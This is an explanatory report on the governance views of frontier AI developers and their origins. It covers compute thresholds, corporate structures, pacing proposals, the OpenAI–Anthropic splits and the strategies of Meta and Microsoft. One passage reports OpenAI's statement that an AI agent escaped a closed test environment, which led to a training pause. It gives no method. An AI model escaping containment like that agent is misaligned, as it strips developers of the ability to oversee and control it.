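# How frontier AI developers think AI should be governed, and where those views come from

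## What is a frontier AI developer, and what does its governance philosophy consist of?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model is a large program that learns from huge quantities of text, images and code, and can write, program, analyse and carry out tasks on a computer instead of doing one narrow job. A developer's governance philosophy is its view of who should control such systems, by what rules and at what pace, both inside the company and in society.

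The three leading AI developers in late 2026 are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, train models on a comparable scale. A wider list includes Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which train their own general-purpose models, though these are not usually the most capable. Several of the younger companies came out of splits at DeepMind or OpenAI.

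| Developer | Founded | Organisation of origin | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Independent London start-up, bought by Google in 2014 | Part of Google, a listed for-profit group |
| OpenAI | 2015 | New nonprofit | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation |
| xAI | 2023 | Start-up of Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company |
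| Meta | 2004 | None (social media company) | Listed for-profit company |
| Microsoft | 1975 | None (software company) | Listed for-profit company |
| Amazon | 1994 | None (online retailer) | Listed for-profit company |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | Private for-profit company |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | For-profit company |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | For-profit company |

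The legal forms of these companies change. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven of them in July 2025, OpenAI was still planning its conversion to a public benefit corporation, and xAI was a separate company with a Nevada benefit corporation filing.

### Where the frontier begins

A law needs a more precise definition than "at or near the highest level." California adopted one in 2025 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Legislators first set that threshold at $100 million and raised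 it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

Computing power is easy to count but an imperfect guide to capability. Our World in Data, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times California's threshold. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None is for a model from Anthropic, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had the company in first place in the AI race in June. Missing data may account for some of this, since about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave another reason on December 4, 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes him as saying that most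 Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that much of the improvement came from better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25.

Another approach is to define the frontier by company. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that thresholds for models quickly become outdated. They cover ever smaller firms as the technology gets cheaper, and they can miss new methods, as several thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it is not always clear what counts as one model. Rules for the firm could cover everything it builds, including models it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security. Companies are also the better unit for comparing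 views on governance, because they are the ones that take positions on regulation.

### Why the list is short

The main barrier is the cost of computing power. Anthropic has had to disclose its finances because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion of computing commitments from the amended version, though this figure may not cover the same obligations as the leases. Revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales.

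Few companies can raise such sums. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. Even Google, which has an enormous advertising business to draw on, announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, Axios reported. Spending on this scale matters for governance because a company that decides to slow down must still pay for the computers it has booked.

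Staff are scarce too, and they move between a handful of employers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was vice-president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, was its vice-president of safety and policy. Contrary Research lists six more OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic with them. Competition for staff gives employees some influence over policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He writes that rivals then become much more interested in that practice. However, he is describing his own company's success and gives no figures for the effect.

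### Two questions under one word

"Governance" can mean control of a company or control of a technology. Shareholders, directors and founders settle who runs the company. The question of who should control the technology also involves legislatures, regulators, courts and treaties, and developers try to influence the answer. For Ball, governing means setting rules for the use of systems and resources, with ways to enforce them, resolve disputes and hold rule-breakers accountable. It need not mean absolute control, and often works through incentives such as fines or legal protections.

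A company's answers to the two questions can differ. Anthropic's founders are arranging to keep a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, while its chief executive asks for a government agency that could block the company's releases. The critic Dave Karpf combines the questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

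Two legal devices matter most inside the companies. One is the public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for the shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against other aims. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, names two such aims: the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Having to balance these aims leaves directors a good deal of discretion.

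The other device is to issue classes of shares with unequal votes, so that someone can control a company without owning most of it. Anthropic plans five classes. The Class A shares on sale to the public carry one vote each, while Class N shares, mostly held by business partners, carry almost none. A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds parallels at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and at the New York Times.

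A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, a practice called open weights. Publication is hard to undo. Ball notes that the developer often cannot monitor what users do with the model, and that a malicious user can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Open weights also help competition, research and the spread of the technology. In April 2025 Ball thought these benefits probably outweighed the added risk at the frontier, but he warned that the balance could change.

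A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a company might tighten security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. The law addresses extreme harms, which the National Law Review describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

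State laws like California's raise the issue of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A developer that favours pre-emption may want one strong national standard, or it may want to remove the state rules without putting much in their place. These positions differ in what the federal law would contain.

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. The term spread in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make a model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed fixed steps. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory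 would adopt common limits, based partly on how well its models predict text, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the effort but sees drawbacks in the text-prediction measure, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

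### What companies say and what they do

A developer's stated outlook on governance is what it says in charters, essays, policy papers and testimony. Its inferred outlook is the view that its conduct suggests, including its lobbying, spending, contracts, releases and changes to its own rules. When the two differ, conduct that requires the company to give something up deserves more weight, because a company that did not hold the view would have had a reason to act otherwise. An essay takes little effort to write, and it can win over customers, recruits and regulators whether or not its author means it.

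*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this argument from international relations to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguishes four kinds. A public promise to test models ties the company's hands, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification imposes costs in instalments. A company can partly recover a fourth kind of cost later, as when it invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret. Words can therefore count as evidence too, if they are specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

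Two events in autumn 2026 show how this works in practice. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and from then on would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment (a model's adherence to its developers' intentions) and did not respond to any particular incident. Losing weeks in a close race costs money, but both accounts of the cost come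 from the companies themselves, and OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong, when stopping may also have been the prudent commercial choice.

Anthropic's delay also shows why it is important to record when an outlook was inferred. In late October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators but would otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, it had delayed a model on its own.

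Even when a developer appears to act against its own interests, it can have more than one motive. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the proposed 10^25 threshold might burden Anthropic more than most other developers. But a lower threshold can also reach smaller rivals, for whom compliance is harder. Karpf's broader point about Amodei's September essay is that Amodei runs the company now winning the race and was preparing to list it on the stock market. This is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make the essay insincere.

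### Four points of comparison

Companies differ in their governance philosophies by which danger they fear most, who they think should decide, how binding they want the rules to be, and how fast they want to go. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and shows how far apart companies can be on these questions.

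The danger a company fears most influences the rest of its governance philosophy. Amodei writes about losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has warned that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. A waiting period before release could therefore reduce the risk one company fears while increasing the risk another fears.

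Developers disagree about who should decide whether a model can be released. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, to which developers would certify their own models. Meta rejects review before release, but would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

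How binding a rule is depends on what happens to a company that ignores it. Breaking a voluntary promise damages only its reputation, while breaking a law can bring fines or a ban. A compulsory rule may still demand little. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google's proposed annual audits would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process. A proposal can also call for strict limits without explaining how they would be enforced. Constantin points out that when OpenAI's leaders called on November 30 for shared limits on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if it were breached.

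Developers' views on how fast AI development should go have changed the most. At the start of November, Pielemeier and colleagues described OpenAI as more cautious than Anthropic about endorsing pacing, but by the end of the month OpenAI was proposing limits of its own. Pielemeier and colleagues based their account of Microsoft on a 2023 policy paper, published three years before Amodei's essay, so it is a poor guide to how fast Microsoft wants to go now.

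## How did DeepMind and OpenAI give rise to most of their rivals?

Most of the founders who left DeepMind or OpenAI to start rivals did so after an argument about who could be trusted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. Their reasons are unusually well documented for founders of private companies, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, made many of their emails, messages and private notes public.

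### DeepMind and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Few researchers at the time thought this was realistic, and even fewer worried about what would happen if it succeeded. Legg was one of those who did worry, and he told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the risk that concerned him most for this century, ahead of an engineered disease.

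DeepMind needed money and computers, and in January 2014 Google bought it for a reported £400 million. The founders asked for safeguards as part of the deal. According to press reports and the founders' later statements, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The terms were private, so outsiders could not check whether Google kept to them. The founders later sought more independence from Google, without success.

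The sale alarmed Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. In an interview covered by Fortune (2023), he recalled that Google then had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world", and that its co-founder Larry Page "did not care about safety". Page had called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against machines. Musk told the same story under oath in April 2026 and traced all of OpenAI's history to that insult, Fortune (2026) reported.

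Musk told this story years after OpenAI had become his competitor, and it flatters him, but the fear was real at the time and his co-founders shared it. In February 2016 he wrote to one of them that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. In September 2017 two of them reminded him that he was afraid Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said they were too.

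### OpenAI as a counterweight

OpenAI's founders announced it on December 11, 2015. They included Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher hired away from Google. Musk has said that recruiting Sutskever ended his friendship with Page.

Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the founding statement, in which Brockman, Sutskever and their colleagues described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely"). Their answer to Google's dominance was therefore to remove the profit motive and spread the technology widely. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), its 2015 certificate of incorporation also committed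 it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". An amendment in April 2020 replaced "open source" with a looser commitment to "distribute" the technology.

In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the organisation to be independent of Y Combinator, and from the start he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better than a nonprofit alone. Yet the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) indicate that he largely drafted OpenAI's mission and strongly influenced its early structure.

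### The fight over a for-profit OpenAI, 2017–2018

OpenAI soon needed more money than its donors were giving. It had announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, but its tax filings recorded only about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. Musk gave about $38 million of that.

The research was also becoming more expensive. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips used for training, within a month or two. In July he estimated that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in reply to one of Musk's court filings. The company chose which messages to include and blacked out parts of some, so the selection is one party's evidence, though it includes passages that embarrass OpenAI's own leaders.

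By that summer both sides were considering a for-profit company. Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. When Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions, Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

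They could not agree on who would control the new company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk would barely negotiate on owning between 50% and 60% of it. He also wanted to be chief executive. In mid-September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he described a board that might grow to sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI summarises this episode as Musk demanding "absolute control". That summary omits the dilution he described, although OpenAI published his email in full.

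On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter withdrawing their support for the plan. They argued that the structure gave Musk a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might choose to keep it once the company was close to succeeding, whatever he intended at the time. They told Altman they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of financial gain had kept them from raising the issue of control sooner.

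Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough. He said they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Brockman's private notes complicate the founders' case. The trial judge quoted them in January 2026, and *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports several entries. In September 2017 Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". Zilis had meanwhile told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In November, after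 he and Altman had given Musk the same assurance in person, Brockman wrote that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, with capped returns and under the nonprofit's control.

Musk left before then. At the end of January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI research at Tesla, his car company. OpenAI maintains that he proposed merging it into Tesla and that OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. He resigned from the board in February.

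At the trial eight years later, both sides told a simpler story. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the case was in court because Musk "didn't get his way", and that Musk had stopped donating $5 million a quarter in the middle of the talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that the founders believed no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He also recalled Musk suggesting that control might one day pass to Musk's children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

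The messages from 2017 are better evidence than any of this testimony because they were not written for a jury. They do not support Musk's picture of himself as a steady champion of the nonprofit, since he was negotiating for majority ownership of a for-profit, or the idea that OpenAI's leaders were frank with him about their plans. The jury did not have to choose between the two accounts because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The judge accepted its finding.

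Testimony from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, also bears on the next split. He told the jury that he had once objected to Musk's plans for rapid development as reckless, and that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". His colleagues Dario Amodei and David Luan later gave him a trophy with a golden donkey and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar (2026). Achiam was not a neutral witness, since he had a financial interest in OpenAI that Musk's lawyers questioned him about, but OpenAI's lawyers did bring the trophy to court.

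### Why the Amodeis left

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in January 2021. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study of how the leading models came about, lists among them Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how the performance of such models improves with size. The study says they all left because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. That is the usual explanation, but the people involved have also described the split in other ways.

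Amodei's fullest public explanation came in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, or because it objected to selling AI, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. The issue, he said, was whether an organisation did these things cautiously and honestly enough to earn trust, and whether safety was more than a recruiting message. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out one's own. More recently he has declined to add much. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that success in the market and in public opinion will "speak louder than any drama about why who left what".

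OpenAI described the departure in milder terms. Its December 2020 announcement mentioned no dispute and said that Amodei and his colleagues would probably focus less on products and more on research. In 2026, Altman gave a more personal explanation for the loss of safety researchers in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of the traditional work on AI safety. He conceded a difference in outlook, but not that OpenAI was less safe.

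Journalists have found more personal causes. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, traced the tension to 2016, when Brockman often visited the San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises her reporting on the following years. One early quarrel was over whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei, unlike Brockman, found the idea unacceptable. They later fought over the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei was central to both and tried to limit Brockman's influence on them. He also felt passed over for recognition and for important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

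Brockman's three-stage plan from 2017 gives the first of these stories some support, since it shows that he was thinking about an eventual government project, but it does not mention a sale. Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI cover the later years, and The New Yorker's 2026 investigation drew on more than 200 pages of them, according to Tech Brew. Notes made at the time are less affected by hindsight than an interview, but these come from only one side of the quarrel.

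In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive, and during those days OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, which could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If Sutskever is right, Anthropic's leaders objected to the people running OpenAI more than to the organisation. The merger would have interested someone who mainly wanted safer management, but also someone who mainly wanted to run the larger company.

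Anthropic's founders no longer trusted OpenAI's leadership, but people still dispute how much of that distrust came from decisions about safety and how much from rivalry over projects and credit. The two are hard to separate because whoever controlled the most powerful model also controlled how cautiously it was developed and released.

### Two responses to ChatGPT in 2023

The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, led Google to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI team inside Google that had long worked separately. Fletcher and Khan call Brain the main training ground for the field. Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another co-founder of Anthropic, all worked there before OpenAI. Brain and DeepMind shared hardware. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from it for AlphaGo, its Go-playing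 program. He had heard that Brain's experiments reduced DeepMind's allocation.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the researchers and giving them Google's computing resources would speed up progress. The merger ended a rivalry within Google and put Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, in charge of most of the company's AI research. It also tied DeepMind, which had asked for safeguards in 2014, more closely to Google's products.

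Musk responded by registering his own company, xAI, in March 2023. That month he also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called on all laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. He complained that OpenAI had taught its models to be politically correct, and promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. But Altman testified that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI, citing xAI and its attempts to poach staff as examples.

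A person can want everyone to stop and still prepare in case they do not, so the letter and the new company do not strictly contradict each other. But a six-month pause would also have given a late entrant time to catch up.

xAI recruited from both older laboratories. Igor Babuschkin, one of its co-founders, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI and went back there in 2024. Fletcher and Khan contrast this group with Anthropic's founders, who brought a shared research programme with them, and they find no sign of comparably systematic safety research in the development of xAI's models. Musk merged the company into SpaceX in early 2026.

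### The safety departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Leike wrote in a series of public posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic. His account deserves some weight because he gave specific reasons that OpenAI could have contested but largely accepted. Joining a competitor gave him a reason to think well of his choice, but he had posted his criticism before he announced the move.

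Sutskever praised OpenAI when he left, saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). His later testimony makes this hard to take at face value. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had thought dismissal appropriate. He also conceded that he had relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and had not checked parts of it with the people concerned. The memo was about Altman's honesty as a manager, so it is weaker evidence about the safety of OpenAI's models.

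Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He later estimated that about half of its staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within months. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led work on training models from human feedback, moved to Anthropic in August.

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement committed the company to a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to a business model that would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. They intended to sell nothing until they had built the superintelligence. They did not criticise OpenAI, but their plan would remove the pressure that Leike had complained about.

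Murati left in September 2024, saying that she wanted time to explore on her own, and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her colleagues included Schulman, who had left Anthropic after a few months, Lilian Weng, a former head of safety at OpenAI, and Barret Zoph, who had led the later training of the model GPT-4o. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots for Sutskever's memo, so she too had doubts about Altman. But there is less evidence that a quarrel over safety lay behind her company than behind Anthropic. The company's first statement was about making AI easier to understand and customise, publishing research, and building systems that work with people, not only autonomous ones. In January 2026 Zoph and two other members of the founding team returned to OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan suggest that better offers or OpenAI's greater resources may have drawn them back.

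### What the new companies kept and what they rejected

| Company | Parent | What it kept | What it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google and DeepMind, as the rival it was set up to balance | The goal of AGI; researchers trained at Google | Ownership by a large corporation |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Ever larger models, sold to customers; a public mission | OpenAI's leaders and the priority they gave to safety |
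| xAI | OpenAI | The race for AGI, and rivalry with Google | Nonprofit control, and sharing power with equal co-founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | The goal of superintelligence; research on controlling it | Selling products before reaching the goal |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | OpenAI's methods for refining trained models; commercial products | OpenAI's secrecy about research; a focus on autonomous systems |

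The new companies kept their parent companies' technical approach far more than their arrangements for control. Anthropic built its strategy on research that Kaplan had done at OpenAI, so it needed the same expensive computers as OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan see a contradiction here, because Anthropic's founders had hoped to moderate the race for new products, but Claude's success accelerated it. Similarly, OpenAI's founders had set it up to be free of financial pressure, but within two years they were negotiating over a for-profit.

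The founders drew different lessons about control from the same quarrels. Musk got the position at xAI that his OpenAI co-founders had refused him in 2017. Anthropic's founders had seen how much depended on the judgement of a few people at OpenAI, so they set out to bind their own company with unusual legal arrangements. Sutskever, who had helped block Musk and later remove Altman, came to doubt that a better leader would solve the problem. He testified in 2025 that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be skilled in the use of power, and that picking such a person will be "like choosing between different politicians".

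## Where did Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers get their outlooks?

The views of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the main Chinese developers on who should control AI tend to follow from what they sell and whom they depend on. In China, government policy and a shortage of advanced chips also shape these views. Most of these developers grew out of an existing business, and Zhipu grew out of a university. None of them began with a quarrel over AI safety.

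### Meta

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun has said he took the job on condition that the laboratory publish its research. The laboratory also gave away its tools, including PyTorch, which became standard software for training neural networks. Sharing this work suited Facebook because it made its money from advertising, not from selling research or software, and it benefited when outsiders improved what it released. LeCun thought the idea of AI taking over was far-fetched, so few people at the laboratory shared the fear that led others to found OpenAI.

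Meta extended the practice to language models with Llama in February 2023. At first it offered the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Llama 2, released that July, was free for most commercial uses, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) credits Meta with helping to popularise open-weight language models.

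Zuckerberg explained the policy in a July 2024 essay, and his reasons were largely commercial. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it gave up little revenue by publishing them. He also did not want to depend on another company's closed AI as Meta's apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls such motives "strategic market openness". He also reports that critics use a harsher term, "open washing", for companies that claim the benefits of open source while meeting only part of its definition.

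Meta's commitment to openness weakened when its models fell behind. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division absorbed LeCun's old laboratory, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI teams but spared the new group building its best models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. He doubted that the language models Meta was betting on could lead to human-level intelligence.

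By then, Zuckerberg had already written that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026, Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, the new division's first model, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Yet Meta still argues for openness in public. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* lists it among the companies that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, rallied behind a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Days later, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against control by a few companies and governments. Meta can make a product widely available while keeping its weights private, so his argument no longer depends on Meta releasing weights as it did with Llama.

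### Microsoft

For years Microsoft took part in frontier AI mainly through OpenAI. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI rented Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had little need for its own theory of AGI while OpenAI supplied the models and the mission. But the arrangement left Microsoft exposed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman and gave Microsoft almost no warning.

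Four months later, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run its consumer AI business. He came from Inflection, a start-up he had founded in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board. Most of Inflection's staff moved with him. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, without formally buying the company.

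Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, as Suleyman later explained. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation and the freedom to develop AGI independently, and it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Within days, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that serves people and stays under their control. In April 2026, the companies agreed to make Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

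Microsoft therefore announced a philosophy of superintelligence only after its contract allowed it to build superintelligence. The timing looks opportunistic, and Microsoft's commercial position explains it better than it explains the ideas, which are older. Suleyman was one of the DeepMind founders who asked Google for safeguards, and he argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that governments and companies must learn to contain powerful technologies. Microsoft's outlook owes a great deal to him and might not survive his departure.

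### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon is the largest seller of cloud computing, and it earns money when customers run AI on its machines, whoever made the model. Its Bedrock service offers models from many developers. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. It also builds its own models, called Nova since December 2024. In June 2024 it hired David Luan, a former OpenAI researcher, and much of the staff of his start-up, Adept, to strengthen that work.

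Amazon backs two rival laboratories while building its own models, which makes sense for a company that profits from whichever model its customers choose. Its leaders have published little about who should control advanced AI, so the evidence for its outlook is limited and comes mostly from such business decisions.

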